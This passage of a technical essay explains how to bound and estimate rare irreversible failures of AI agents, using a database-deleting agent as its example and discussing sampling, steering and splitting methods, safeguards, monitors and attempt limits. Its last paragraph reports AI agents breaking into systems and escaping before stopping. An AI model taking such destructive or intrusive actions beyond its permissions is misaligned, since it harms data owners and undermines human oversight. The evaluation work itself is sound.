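| Reset episodes, already done | 10,000 single tasks | Failure rate at the first task |
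| Long runs without resets | 10 runs of 1,000 tasks, one per layout | Changes in the hazard, and a supply of aged states |
| Short runs from aged states | 500 single tasks from each of the 10 final states | Failure rate after 20 days of work |
| Staged release | 5 companies for 50 days, with deletions repairable | Effects of real staff, data and requests |

The short runs from aged states raise the chance of revealing the agent with the bad note from 81% to 94%. Extending each long run by 500 tasks would raise it slightly further, to 96%, but would take another 50 hours, while the short runs can be done in parallel. The short runs also let the developer compare aged and fresh copies directly on the same tasks. If the developer can make only one addition, it should be the long runs, since the aged states come from them.

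The evaluator should try to obtain confidential data both early and late in the long runs. Reid and colleagues cite evidence that models become much worse at withholding information during long interactions. They recommend testing for leaks in interactions about as long as the real task.

The tests stop at task 1,000 and the trial at task 2,500, which leaves the last 200 working days of the year unobserved. To cover them, the developer could let two of the long runs continue during the trial. At six minutes a task, both would complete a simulated year in 52 days, before the ten-week trial ended.

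## Judging what a record without failures proves

Suppose the database agent had completed its 10,000 reset episodes without any irreversible deletions. The observed failure rate would be zero, but using zero to calculate the year's risk would be a mistake, because an agent with a small failure rate can get through 10,000 episodes by luck.

### The rule of three

If the episodes are independent and each has the same chance *p* of a deletion, the chance of *n* episodes in a row without one is (1 − p)ⁿ. To find an upper bound on *p*, the evaluator looks for the rate at which such a clean record would be surprising enough to rule that rate out. By convention this means a 5% chance, so

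(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05.

Taking logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05, or about −3. For small *p*, ln(1 − p) is very close to −p, so *p* is about 3/*n*. This is the *rule of three*: after *n* episodes without failure, the 95% upper bound on the failure rate is about 3/*n*.

For the database agent, the bound is 3/10,000, or 0.03%. The developer estimated the same rate from three deletions in the original test, so the yearly risk at the bound is again 98%. With no deletions, 98% is the highest risk that the test has not ruled out, rather than the best estimate as it was with three, and the true risk could be anywhere from zero to 98%. The 95% means that an agent with a rate above 0.03% would pass this test less than 5% of the time, not that the rate has a 95% probability of being below 0.03%.

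At the upper bound, the chance of a failure within *m* tasks of deployment is 1 − 0.05^(m/n), which depends only on the ratio of deployment length to test length. An agent that completes a test as long as its deployment without failing could still have a 95% chance of failing during deployment. To bring that chance below 1%, the test has to be about 298 times as long as the deployment.

| Failure-free episodes | Highest yearly risk not ruled out |
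|---|---|
| 10,000 | 98% |
| 54,000 | 50% |
| 355,000 | 10% |
| 3.7 million | 1% |
| 37 million | 0.1% |

With six-minute tasks and 1,000 machines, 3.7 million reset episodes would take about 16 days. A developer could run such a test for an important product, but a good agent would probably fail it. An agent with a true yearly risk of 0.5%, half the permitted level, has only a 22% chance of completing 3.7 million episodes without a deletion. To pass 95% of the time, an agent would need a risk about 58 times lower than the permitted level. The developer could plan from the start to allow one deletion, but the test would then need 5.9 million episodes, and the agent with a 0.5% risk would still pass only 32% of the time.

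### Predicting the next year

The upper bound doesn't give the probability that the coming year will pass safely. Bayesian inference does, but it needs a *prior*, which describes how likely the evaluator considered each possible failure rate before the test. The simplest choice is a uniform prior, which treats every rate from 0 to 100% as equally likely. After *n* safe tasks, the chance that the next *m* are also safe is then

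∫(1 − p)ⁿ⁺ᵐ dp ÷ ∫(1 − p)ⁿ dp = (n + 1)/(n + m + 1),

with both integrals running from 0 to 1. For the database agent this is 10,001/22,501, or 44%, which leaves a 56% chance of a deletion during the year. The figure is lower than 98% because it averages over all the rates that could have produced the clean record, instead of taking the highest one that the test allows.

*Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems* (Littlewood and Strigini, 1993) gives a similar result for software that runs continuously. If the software has worked for some period without failing, and the observer has no other evidence, it has an even chance of working for another period of the same length.

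A uniform prior is very pessimistic about the agent before the test, although it may sound neutral. It gives the agent a 1 in 12,501 chance of getting through a year without a deletion, and most companies would not consider buying an agent they thought was this bad. However, a more optimistic prior can produce almost any answer. Suppose the evaluator starts with a 50% belief that the agent never makes an irreversible deletion, and spreads the other 50% uniformly over all rates. After the same 10,000 clean episodes, the chance of a deletion during the year is 0.006%, about 10,000 times lower than with the uniform prior. The clean record seems to prove that the agent never makes an irreversible deletion, because the uniform part of this prior consists almost entirely of agents that delete data constantly, and the test would have exposed nearly all of them.

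### Assuming only part of a prior

Conservative Bayesian methods avoid some of this arbitrariness. The evaluator states only the beliefs that the evidence supports, considers every prior consistent with them, and reports the worst result. *Probabilistic Model Checking of Robots Deployed in Extreme Environments* (2018) gives the example of an evaluator who is 90% confident that the chance of a catastrophic failure is below 0.001 and makes no further assumption about it.

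*Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems* (Salako and Muhammad, 2025) gives formulas that let us apply this to the database agent.

| Belief before the test | Chance of a deletion in the year, after 10,000 clean episodes |
|---|---|
| All rates equally likely | 56% |
| 50% that it never deletes, otherwise all rates equally likely | 0.006% |
| 50% that it never deletes, nothing else assumed | At most 20% |
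| 90% that its rate is below one in a million, nothing else assumed | At most 4.3% |
| 90% that it never deletes, nothing else assumed | At most 3.1% |

In the third row, the worst prior assigns the remaining 50% probability to a deletion rate of about 0.008% per task. An agent with that rate has a 44% chance of passing the test and then a 64% chance of deleting something during the year. This rate is the worst case because a higher one would probably have caused a deletion during the test, and a lower one would make a deletion during the year less likely. The evaluator only has to accept that nothing rules this rate out, even if they don't think it is likely.

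This caution can increase the number of tests required more than tenfold. Salako and Muhammad start from a case in which a uniform prior requires 4,602 tests without failure to support a 99% chance that the next 46 uses will succeed. They then keep only that prior's probabilities that the failure rate is below one in a million, between one in a million and one in 10,000, or higher. Under the worst prior consistent with those probabilities, the requirement rises to 46,861 tests. With the uniform prior, the same 4,602 tests also support a 90% chance of 500 further successes, but the conservative method requires 49,322 tests for that claim. The worst prior depends on the claim, so an evaluator can't choose one "cautious" prior and reuse it for every question.

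A single failure can invalidate the argument. If the evaluator assumes only that there is some chance the agent never deletes anything, one deletion rules out that possibility and leaves no limit on the deletion rate. The worst-case chance of a safe year then falls to zero. The real test had three deletions, so it would need a prior with more assumptions about agents that sometimes fail.

### Very reliable software

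Engineers faced this problem long before AI agents existed. A common requirement for critical aircraft systems was fewer than one catastrophic failure per billion hours of operation, and two papers from 1993 explain why testing alone could not show that software met this standard.

Butler and Finelli, in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, consider a system with a one-in-a-billion chance of failing during a ten-hour mission. Its mean time to failure is ten billion hours, so an engineer testing one copy would wait more than a million years, on average, to see a failure. With 10,000 copies, the average wait would still be 114 years.

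Fixing bugs as they appear doesn't shorten the wait enough. In one program that Butler and Finelli examine, the failure probability per input was 98% after the first fix and 0.08% after the sixth. If this trend continued, the engineers would have to remove 23 bugs to reach the target. The 23rd would cause failures so rarely that it would take about 340,000 years to appear.

The argument is weaker for software that receives few inputs and is quick to test. If the aircraft system received one input a day and engineers could test ten a second, the expected wait would be only 1.3 years. The database agent is closer to this case, since it does 50 tasks a day and a developer can test thousands of copies in parallel. Its target, a yearly risk of 1%, is also much less strict and corresponds to about one deletion in 1.2 million tasks.

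Littlewood and Strigini ask what a person must already believe for a short test to be convincing. In one of their examples, someone sees software run for 1,000 hours without failure and concludes that it has an even chance of running for a million hours. To reach that conclusion, the person must have given it a 46% chance before the test, so the 1,000 hours raised the probability by only four percentage points.

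Other evidence can justify some of that confidence, but usually not enough. If a developer's previous four agents all met the required standard, and nothing else is known, the formula gives the fifth a 5/6 chance of meeting it too. Even this assumes that the new agent is similar to the earlier ones, and Littlewood and Strigini point out that nobody has a convincing measure of similarity for software. They argue that even if software were very reliable, its makers could not know this until people had used it for a very long time.

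They suggest designing the surrounding system so that the software doesn't need to be so reliable. British guidance at the time told nuclear engineers never to assume that safety-critical software would fail less than once in 10,000 demands. That failure rate can be good enough for an emergency shutdown system that rarely has to act. For the database agent, the same rate per task would mean a 71% chance of a deletion during the year.

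### Driverless cars

*Driving to Safety*, a 2016 RAND Corporation study by Kalra and Paddock, applied the same reasoning to driverless cars. Crashes in the United States then killed 1.09 people per 100 million miles driven. By the rule of three, driverless cars would have to drive 275 million miles without a death to show with 95% confidence that their rate was no higher. That would take 100 cars 12.5 years, driving day and night at 25 miles an hour. If the cars were actually 20% safer than human drivers, they would have to drive 11 billion miles to have an 80% chance of showing the difference, which would take the same fleet about 500 years.

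At that time, Google's driverless cars had covered about 1.3 million miles. Their successor, the taxi service Waymo, had covered 271.3 million miles without a human driver by the end of June 2026. That total is close to the 275 million miles in Kalra and Paddock's simplest case, but it supports very different conclusions for different kinds of harm.

| Outcome | Expected for human drivers over 271.3 million miles | Waymo |
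|---|---|---|
| Crashes with any reported injury | About 1,020 | About 180 |
| Crashes with a serious injury or death | About 58 | About 3 |
| Deaths, at the 2013 national rate | About 3 | No separate figure |

The first two comparisons use human crash rates from the same areas, adjusted for where Waymo's cars drive most. Waymo's cars had 82% fewer injury crashes, and the counts are large enough to make chance a very unlikely explanation. Kalra and Paddock estimated that it would take 161 million miles to demonstrate a 20% improvement in injuries. Waymo's cars have driven more miles than that, and the difference to detect is much larger. Three serious-injury crashes are too few to estimate that rate precisely, but even the upper end of a 95% interval for a count of three (8.8) is about 85% below the number Waymo expects for human drivers.

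Waymo doesn't claim a reduction in deaths, because it hasn't driven enough miles to detect one. At the national rate, only about three deaths would be expected over those miles, so by the rule of three, even a record with no deaths would barely show that Waymo's rate is lower. The serious-injury result makes a lower death rate plausible, but fatal crashes may differ from those that cause serious injuries.

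The exposure also has to match the claim. Waymo's comparison covers city streets in places without appreciable snow, and excludes freeways. It combines all software versions, so it describes the service's record to date, not the safety of the next release, which Waymo assesses separately. The record does not refute Kalra and Paddock's argument that test driving could not prove safety before the cars were in public use, because most of Waymo's evidence comes from operating the service.

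### What breaks the bound

The rule of three applies only to the kind of task and agent in the test. Littlewood and Strigini note that the same operating system can be much more reliable at one site than another. Suppose the database agent can make an irreversible deletion only when it changes a table's structure, and that such changes make up 1% of test tasks but 5% of the company's. The test then contains only 100 of these tasks, while the year contains 625. The deployment has 6.25 times as many as the test, instead of the 1.25 times it would have if the shares were equal, and the highest yearly risk not ruled out rises from 98% to practically 100%. If the test includes no structural changes, it gives no bound on the risk.

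Even a representative test can easily miss a rare failure. Uesato, Kumar and colleagues (2018), in *Rigorous Agent Evaluation*, trained a simulated humanoid to stand without falling. It fell about once in 110,000 episodes, so a test of 10,000 episodes would show no falls 91% of the time. An evaluator would need about 330,000 random episodes for a 95% chance of seeing a fall, more than the 300,000 used to train the humanoid. The rule of three correctly accounts for the chance of missing such a failure, but a report that gives only "no failures in 10,000 episodes" may not.

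A changed model needs its own evidence. A developer who finds a deletion, fixes the apparent cause and restarts the count from zero is assuming that the fix worked. Salako and Muhammad describe a more cautious approach from earlier work by Littlewood and Wright, who keep the failure in the record and assume that the fix changed nothing. With the uniform prior, one failure then raises the total number of tests required from 4,602 to 9,229. This is still not the worst case. Littlewood and Strigini warn that a bad fix can introduce a new fault far more serious than the old one.

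Repeatedly restarting the count also invalidates the bound, even if the agent never changes. An agent whose deletion rate is exactly at the 0.03% bound has a 5% chance of completing 10,000 episodes without a deletion. If the evaluator restarts the count after every deletion, the agent will eventually produce a clean run of 10,000, on average after about 63,000 episodes and 19 deletions. An evaluator who reported only the final run would give the same bound as one who ran an honest test. Testing ten equally bad agents and releasing one that passes has a similar effect, since there is a 40% chance that at least one will pass. The evaluator should fix the number of episodes in advance and report every run.

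The bound can be furthest off when an agent carries state from one task to the next. The agent with the bad note would pass 10 million one-task episodes, and the rule of three would give an upper bound of 0.4% on its yearly risk, when the true figure is 99.6%. Butler and Finelli raise the same problem in a footnote, writing that if the failure probability changes over time, engineers have to test the system in states from each point of the mission, which takes even more testing.

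The evaluator can avoid assuming a constant hazard by counting complete years instead of tasks. Each simulated year either contains a deletion or doesn't, and the rule of three applies to years. Ten failure-free years are still consistent with a yearly risk as high as 26%. Showing that the risk is below 1% takes 298 failure-free years, or 3.7 million tasks, the same number as with reset episodes. On 298 machines, the test would take 52 days. For the same amount of computing, the developer would learn about whole trajectories instead of first tasks, provided the simulated years are independent and resemble those of real customers.

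## Estimating failures too rare to appear in tests

By the rule of three, the developer would need 3.7 million failure-free episodes to show that the database agent's yearly risk is below 1%. Most of those episodes would contain nothing dangerous and would add almost no information. An evaluator can learn more from each episode by concentrating on the tasks or moments where a failure is most likely, as long as the final calculation corrects for this choice. *Rare Event Analysis of Large Language Models* (2026) describes such work on language models as still at an early stage, although some of the techniques are decades old.

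| Method | What the evaluator does | Main assumption | Tested on language models with |
|---|---|---|---|
| Repeated sampling | Runs the same task many times from the same state | The runs are independent | Single replies |
| Extreme-value forecasting | Estimates the risk of each task and extrapolates from the highest | Riskier tasks continue the pattern seen in the test | Single replies and multiple-choice answers |
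| Importance sampling | Makes failures more common, then corrects the count | The altered runs include every important way of failing | Single replies and short texts |
| Multilevel splitting | Restarts runs from milestones on the way to a failure | The milestones pick out runs that are closer to failing | Single replies |

### Repeating the same task

Electronics engineers use heat or high voltage to make weak components fail sooner. *Evaluating LLM Safety Under Repeated Inference via Accelerated Prompt Stress Testing* (Broadwater, 2026) adapted this idea to language models by repeating each prompt many times, sometimes at a higher temperature, which makes a model's output more random. The main experiment used 90 prompts from 18 risk categories. With three replies per prompt, GPT-OSS-20B and Gemma 3N E4B had nearly equal safety scores, 0.989 and 0.978 out of 1. But with 100 replies per prompt,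 GPT-OSS-20B failed 7.8% of the time and Gemma 19.5%.

The size of the difference depends on what counts as a failure.

| Replies counted as failures | GPT-OSS-20B | Gemma 3N E4B | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful content | 1.3% | 5.4% | 4.2 |
| Harmful content, or no explicit refusal | 1.7% | 19.5% | 11.4 |
| Either of these, or nonsense | 7.8% | 19.5% | 2.5 |

Extra sampling can't be the only reason the two tests disagree. Converted to the scale of the safety scores, the results from 100 replies would be 0.924 for GPT-OSS-20B and 0.876 for Gemma. Averaging more replies to the same prompts at the same settings makes a score more precise but doesn't push it down. If the replies were independent, these drops are too large to be chance, so something else, perhaps the grading, probably differed between the tests.

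Sampling each prompt repeatedly reveals which ones occasionally lead to failures. In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) gave five models 313 harmful requests. When Llama 3.1 8B replied once to each request, always choosing the most likely next token, it answered 1.6% of them harmfully. When it generated 10,000 random samples per request, 74% of the requests produced at least one harmful answer. For Phi-4, the share rose from 1% to 27%.

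The evaluator of the database agent could likewise run 100 of the company's past requests 100 times each. This would cover less of the company's work than running 10,000 different requests once each, but it would give much better information about which requests are dangerous. Raising the temperature might not speed up the search, since GPT-OSS-20B's failure rate fell from about 8% to 3% when Broadwater raised the temperature from 0 to 0.8.

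Repeating a request many times can still miss very rare failures. If a request has a one-in-a-million chance of causing a deletion, 100,000 runs will produce no deletions 90% of the time. Broadwater also treats each reply as an independent trial and notes that the method does not model drift, correlated failures or an agent's memory.

### Extrapolating from the riskiest queries

A deployment contains many more queries than a test, so its riskiest query is probably worse than any that the evaluator has tried. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, estimate how much worse. They first measure each test query's *elicitation probability*, the chance *p* that one reply to it shows the unwanted behaviour. They then convert this into a score,

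ψ = −ln(−ln p),

which rises as *p* rises. Extreme-value theory, the statistics of maximums, gives reasons to expect a simple pattern among the highest scores. If *S*(ψ) is the share of queries that score above ψ, then

ln S(ψ) = aψ + b.

Jones and colleagues fit *a* and *b* to the ten highest scores in the test. To find the score that one query in *n* exceeds, they set *S* to 1/*n*, which gives

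Q(n) = −(ln n + b)/a.

(The paper prints this with the sign of *b* reversed.) Converting the score back gives the forecast probability, exp(−exp(−Q)). In this model, each tenfold increase in the number of queries multiplies −ln *p* by the same fraction.

Suppose that one request in 100 gives the database agent at least a one-in-a-million (10⁻⁶) chance of making an irreversible deletion, and one in 1,000 gives it at least a one-in-10,000 (10⁻⁴) chance. The exponent goes from −6 to −4 when the requests are ten times rarer, so the evaluator multiplies it by two thirds for each further tenfold increase in rarity.

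| Share of requests | Chance of a deletion is at least | Source |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 0.0001% | Measured |
| 1 in 1,000 | 0.01% | Measured |
| 1 in 10,000 | 0.2% | Forecast |
| 1 in 100,000 | 1.7% | Forecast |

Jones and colleagues tested the method on requests for instructions to make 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances, with 100,000 generated queries per substance. They used 100 to 1,000 queries to forecast the highest elicitation probability among 10,000 to 90,000 others. The forecast was within a factor of ten of the true value 72% of the time. It was too low in 34% of cases, compared with 72% for a log-normal baseline, which fits a bell curve to all the scores instead of a line to the highest ten. Underestimates matter more for safety because they could lead a developer to release a model that is too dangerous.

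The average error was 1.7 orders of magnitude, or a factor of 50. If this average covers the same forecasts as the 72%, the other 28% were typically wrong by a factor of at least 3,000. These large errors involved tiny probabilities, since the average absolute error was always below two percentage points. But a tiny probability can become a serious risk over a long deployment, so errors this large could still change the decision.

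The method can also forecast the chance of at least one bad reply among all *n* queries, which can be high even when no single query is very risky. It does this by using the elicitation probabilities as the hazards in the formula for ruin probability. With 1,000 test queries, the forecasts were off by a factor of 20 on average, compared with about 300 for the baseline.

To measure so many small probabilities with little computation, Jones and colleagues mostly calculated the chance of one fixed harmful answer directly from the model's token probabilities. An evaluator can't do this for a deletion that many different sequences of commands could cause. In a smaller experiment, they sampled whole replies from Claude 3.5 Haiku and searched them for a keyword, and the method's average error was only a factor of about 1.5. Those probabilities were high enough to measure with 100 to 500 replies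 per query, so the experiment doesn't show that the method is equally accurate for much rarer failures.

The test queries must also come from the same distribution as the real ones. Replaying past requests, as in OpenAI's Deployment Simulation, can help, but users may change what they ask for and attackers may adapt to the model. Even with the right distribution, a small test can miss an entire kind of request. Suppose one request in 5,000 asks the agent to restore an old backup over live data, and only these requests are dangerous. A test of 1,000 requests would have an 82% chance of including none of them, and a line fitted to the other requests would not capture their risk.

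Small changes in wording can also change the risk. Angell and colleagues had another model rewrite 309 of the harmful requests 25 times each, without trying to break the target's safeguards. For a question about spreading xenophobia, Phi-4's estimated chance of a harmful answer rose from about one in a million to 19% in the worst rewrite. They then used 30% of the rewrites to predict the highest risks in the other 70%, with good results. But they split the rewrites at random, so both parts almost certainly contained versions of every request, and predicting the risk of unfamiliar requests would be harder.

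### Making failures more common and correcting the count

Uesato and colleagues distinguished finding a failure from estimating how often failures happen. Their simulated humanoid fell about once in 110,000 ordinary episodes. They trained a predictor to recognise starting positions from which it was likely to fall, and testing those positions produced a fall after a median of 33 episodes. This is very useful to a developer who wants to fix the humanoid, but treating one fall in 33 episodes as the failure rate would give 3%, more than 3,000 times the true rate.

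A search doesn't give a rate because it chooses difficult cases without accounting for how rarely they occur. *Importance sampling* makes that correction by giving each failure a weight. If *P*(x) is the probability of case *x* in ordinary use and *Q*(x) is its probability in the altered test, the estimated failure rate from *N* runs is

(1/N) × Σ P(xᵢ)/Q(xᵢ), summed over the runs that fail.

Suppose that only 1% of the database agent's tasks change a table's structure, and that 3% of these end in an irreversible deletion. An ordinary test of 10,000 tasks would contain about 100 structural changes and 3 deletions. If the evaluator instead makes half the tasks structural changes, there will be about 150 deletions. Each has a weight of 0.01/0.5, or 0.02, so together they count as 3, and the estimated rate is still 0.03%. The standard error is about 8% of the estimate with 150 deletions, compared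 with 58% with 3.

The altered test has to cover every important way of failing. If the evaluator tested only structural changes, reweighting could not recover the risk of deletions during other tasks. If the evaluator included those tasks but rarely sampled them, the estimate would usually be too low and occasionally far too high, because any failure that did appear would have a huge weight.

This requirement explains why the method speeds up estimation less than searching. For the humanoid, Uesato and colleagues made the search for a first failure about 3,100 times faster. To estimate the failure rate to within a factor of three, with 95% confidence, they needed about 15,000 episodes instead of 510,000, a 34-fold reduction. They had trained the predictor on earlier versions of the humanoid, which fell more often, so the method assumes that the final version fails in similar ways.

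Language models choose their outputs at random, so an evaluator can also change the model instead of the task. Angell and colleagues added a direction associated with harmful answers to a model's internal activations and sampled replies from this less safe version. They weighted each reply by its probability under the original model divided by its probability under the altered one. If a harmful reply has a one-in-a-million chance under the original model and a one-in-100 chance under the altered one, it counts as one ten-thousandth of a failure. The estimates generally matched those from plain sampling while using 10 to 20 times fewer replies, and 500 replies were enough to measure probabilities of around one in 10,000. The method requires access to the model's internals, which outside evaluators often lack.

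Yang, Mittal and colleagues (2026), in *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment*, went further by training a copy of the model to produce the rare event. They tested over 300 events with probabilities as low as one in a billion. For those below one in ten million, the method used on average over 800 times less computing than plain sampling, including the training. With 128 samples per estimate from the small model GPT-2, 95% of these estimates were typically within a factor of 16 of the true value.

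Yang and colleagues mention the deletion of a production database as a motivation, but most of their events were the appearance of a chosen token in a text of at most 50 tokens. They could check their results because they could calculate the true probabilities of these events. An agent's trajectory is much longer, and its weight is the product of one ratio for every token the model writes. If each ratio were 1.01, the weight would be 1.6 after 50 tokens and about 10⁴³ after 10,000. In practice some ratios are above 1 and others below, but the weights of long trajectories can still vary so much that one or two trajectories determine the estimate.

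Altering only a small part of the run can limit this problem. Angell and colleagues sometimes used the unsafe version for only the first few tokens and then let the original model continue, so every later ratio was 1. An evaluator could similarly steer the database agent only when it decides whether to check for a backup. Angell and colleagues also give a formula for multi-turn conversations with a simulated user, but have not tested it.

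The evaluator still needs to choose which behaviour to encourage. A deletion either happens or doesn't, so there is no natural score for how close a run came to one. Yang and colleagues suggest training the altered model towards a necessary step, such as sending a delete command. If many of these commands are harmless, the evaluator wastes some runs, but the estimate can still be correct. But if the agent can also destroy data by overwriting a table, an estimate based on a model trained only to send delete commands may miss much of the risk.

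### Restarting from milestones

*Multilevel splitting* divides a rare failure into steps that are each fairly common. *A Statistical Approach to Assessing Neural Network Robustness* (2018), which applies it to neural networks, traces the method to a 1951 paper by Kahn and Harris. The evaluator chooses milestones that lead to the failure, saves the state of each run that reaches one, and starts several new runs from there. *Multilevel branching splitting algorithm for estimating rare event probabilities* (2016) compares the milestones to gateways, which a process visits much more often than the rare event itself. If every failure passes through milestones 1 and 2 in order, and the failure itself is milestone 3, then

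P(failure) = P(1) × P(2, given 1) × P(3, given 2).

Suppose the company erases the database agent's memory every night, so each day is a separate run. The first milestone is a note that describes a live table as disposable, the second is a decision to clear that table, and the third is the permanent loss of its data. One run in 100 reaches the first milestone before the day ends. Of those runs, one in 100 reaches the second milestone the same day, and of those, one in 100 reaches the third.

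| Stage | Where the runs start | Runs | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | The start of the day | 10,000 | 100 write the note |
| 2 | 100 saved states, 100 runs from each | 10,000 | 100 decide to clear the table |
| 3 | 100 saved states, 100 runs from each | 10,000 | 100 destroy the data |

The estimated risk is (1/100)³, or one in a million per day, which comes to 0.025% over a year of 250 days. The estimate took 30,000 runs, most of them shorter than a full day. An evaluator who simulated 30,000 complete days instead would have a 97% chance of seeing no deletion. At best, the splitting estimate has a standard error of 17% of its value, and direct testing would need about 34 million simulated days to match that.

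The estimate is less precise if the saved states differ in risk. If only one note in 100 is misleading enough to cause a deletion, there is a 37% chance that none of the 100 saved notes is, and the estimate will then be zero. The remedy is to collect more notes in the first stage, since restarting more often from the same harmless notes will not help.

Each stage must also start from states that the previous stage produced. The evaluator can't multiply rates from three separate tests that each start from a clean state, because one hidden cause could make all three steps happen together, as in the earlier campaign example. Yanambaka Venkata and colleagues make the related point that testing components separately has no advantage over testing the whole system if failures can depend on each other in any way.

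Splitting has had modest results on language models so far. In *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models*, Liu, Didier and colleagues (2026) pause a model at intervals while it writes, group similar unfinished replies, and continue roughly the same number from each group. When they copy a reply, they divide its weight among the copies. Unlike the database example, this procedure also keeps some replies that seem harmless, so the estimate can include failures that arise in unexpected ways. The estimate is correct on average however the replies are grouped, but poor grouping makes it very imprecise.

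In one experiment, a small model wrote a toxic continuation of a children's story about 1.2 times in 100,000. The best groupings were about twice as efficient as plain sampling, and used the model's internal activations at first and a toxicity score later. Grouping by the toxicity score throughout was less efficient than plain sampling, probably because the beginning of a story rarely shows how it will end. Random grouping was worse still, and 91% of its estimates were zero. For the database agent, badly chosen milestones could similarly make splitting worse than running more tests.

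No published study seems to have used splitting to estimate how often a language-model agent causes a rare, irreversible failure. The closest work is by Yanambaka Venkata and colleagues, who describe their milestone tests as a form of splitting and use them to certify a limit on the risk of a whole campaign. Agents can be restarted partway through a task. In *Executable Prefix Values for Locating Agent Failures*, Shen, Tang and colleagues (2026) reconstructed intermediate states from 107 failed runs of two coding agents and measured the chance of success from each state. They also asked four models to identify the first mistake in each run. At 66% of the steps the models picked, the agent's chance of success did not drop. An evaluator should therefore check that a proposed milestone raises the risk of failure before building a test around it.

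### When the tasks belong to one run

The forecasts of Jones and of Angell treat the queries in a deployment as independent draws. They correct for the larger number of queries but not for path dependence, because each query's probability of failure comes from testing that query alone, without the work that would precede it.

The agent that becomes dangerous only after writing a bad note has a true yearly risk of 99.6%. Repeating requests from an empty memory, extrapolating from the riskiest requests, and importance sampling over single tasks would each give a forecast of zero. Measuring each request from an aged state would help only if the evaluator also knew how often such states arise.

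Splitting can handle this because a restarted run keeps its memory. Suppose the evaluator runs 200 sessions of 50 tasks without clearing the memory between tasks. The agent will probably make no deletions, but about 5 sessions will contain the bad note. Starting 40 new sessions from each of those 5 states takes at most another 10,000 tasks and should produce about 10 deletions. The evaluator can then estimate both the 0.05% chance of writing the note and the 0.1% chance of a deletion at each task after that, and use the earlier formula for this agent to calculate the yearly risk. Even if the true chance of writing the note were a third of the estimate, the yearly risk would be about 85%.

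This works only if someone reads the agent's memory and realises that the note is dangerous. Otherwise, the evaluator has no reason to restart from those five states, and the test will most likely end without a failure.

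## Limiting exposure and revising the estimate after release

The company can use the evaluator's hazard estimate to limit how much work the agent may do. For a single task, the simplest limit is a maximum number of attempts. Bouke derives this maximum from the competing-hazards model, in which a run ends in completion, a safe stop or an escape.

### From a tolerance to a limit

With a constant escape hazard *e* and total hazard *h*, the earlier formula puts the chance of an escape within *K* attempts at (e/h) × [1 − (1 − h)ᴷ]. Let *ε* be the highest chance of an escape that the company will accept. Requiring the formula's result to be at most *ε* and solving for *K* gives

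K_max = ln(1 − εh/e) / ln(1 − h), rounded down.

With an escape hazard of 0.001, a total hazard of 0.05 and a tolerance of 1%, *εh*/*e* is 0.5. The formula gives ln 0.5 / ln 0.95, or 13.5, so the limit is 13 attempts. The chance of an escape is 0.97% within 13 attempts and 1.02% within 14. With no limit, it would be *e*/*h*, or 2%, so a company that tolerates 2% doesn't need a limit.

The limit is very sensitive to *e*. If the escape hazard were 0.002, the limit would fall to 5 attempts, and if it were 0.0005, no limit would be necessary. Few tests can measure a rare hazard to within a factor of two, so using the upper end of the interval for *e* is safer than using the best estimate.

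Bouke stresses that the formula assumes the hazards are constant and unaffected by the limit. If the escape hazard tripled after the fifth attempt, the limit in this example would be 7 instead of 13. An agent that knows its limit may also take more risks as the limit approaches. The evaluator should then measure the hazards under the planned limit, add up the risk attempt by attempt, and stop at the last attempt that keeps the total within the tolerance.

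A limit also reduces the number of tasks completed. At 13 attempts, 51% of runs would still be going. If the hazards are constant, stopping these runs reduces completions and escapes by the same proportion, so the number of escapes per completed task doesn't change. If staff resubmit the unfinished tasks, the new runs bring back the risk that the limit removed.

Limits work better when some tasks are impossible, because stopping those runs early doesn't prevent any task from being completed. In the earlier database agent example, cutting the limit from 20 commands to 10 would lower the completion rate on possible tasks only from 91% to 89%, and would lower the deletion risk on an impossible task from 0.15% to 0.09%.

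Over the year, each task counts as an attempt and only a deletion ends the run, so *h* equals *e*. The next table uses the measured rate of 0.03% and the upper end of its 95% interval.

| Tolerated chance of a deletion | Tasks allowed at 0.03% | Tasks allowed at 0.088% |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 33 | 11 |
| 10% | 351 | 119 |
| 50% | 2,310 | 787 |

If the company tolerates a 1% chance of a permanent loss, the agent would reach that limit before the end of its first day. Replacing it with a fresh copy wouldn't help, because the company's data would still face the same hazard. To run the agent for a year within that limit, the company would have to make permanent losses about 370 times rarer.

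### What each safeguard changes

| Measure | What it changes | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Backups that the agent can't reach | Turns absorbing failures into repairable ones | Storage, practice restores, and work lost since the last copy |
| Narrower permissions | Lowers the chance that a forbidden attempt takes effect | Some legitimate tasks become impossible |
| Resets | Clear carried state | The agent loses useful notes |
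| Limits on tasks or commands | Cut exposure | Unfinished work |
| A way to stop that the software honours | Ends more runs safely | Staff time, and some solvable tasks abandoned |
| A monitor that can end a run | Ends some runs before they do damage | False alarms interrupt good runs |

Suppose the company's staff can restore the data from backups after 95% of deletions. The hazard of a permanent loss falls from 0.03% to 0.0015% per task, and the risk for the year falls from 98% to 17%. The company should still expect 3.75 deletions, each of which interrupts work. Adding permissions that block nine in ten deletions could reduce the risk of permanent loss much further, but only if backups and permissions fail in different cases.

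| Arrangement | Expected permanent losses in a year | Chance of at least one |
|---|---|---|
| As tested | 3.75 | 98% |
| Permissions only | 0.375 | 31% |
| Backups only | 0.19 | 17% |
| Both, failing independently | 0.019 | 1.9% |
| Both, failing together as often as possible | 0.19 | 17% |

The last row could apply if an agent with an administrator's password can get past the permissions and also erase the backups.

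Backups alone would bring the risk down to 1% only if restoring failed less than once in 373 deletions. By the rule of three, showing this takes about 1,100 successful restores in a row. Staff can automate this test without running the agent, so it requires far fewer resources than running millions of episodes. However, the planted deletions have to resemble the agent's own, and the test doesn't measure the risk of leaks.

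Narrower permissions can make some tasks impossible, and an agent with an impossible task keeps trying for longer. A company that tightens permissions should therefore also give the agent a way to stop, which agents do sometimes use. Bouke reports that Google's Gemini stopped in all three of its intrusions during one evaluator's tests, once it recognised that the target was real. A model at Anthropic also stopped when it realised that the computer it had broken into was unrelated to its task. Stopping may have limited the harm, but it came too late to prevent the escape.

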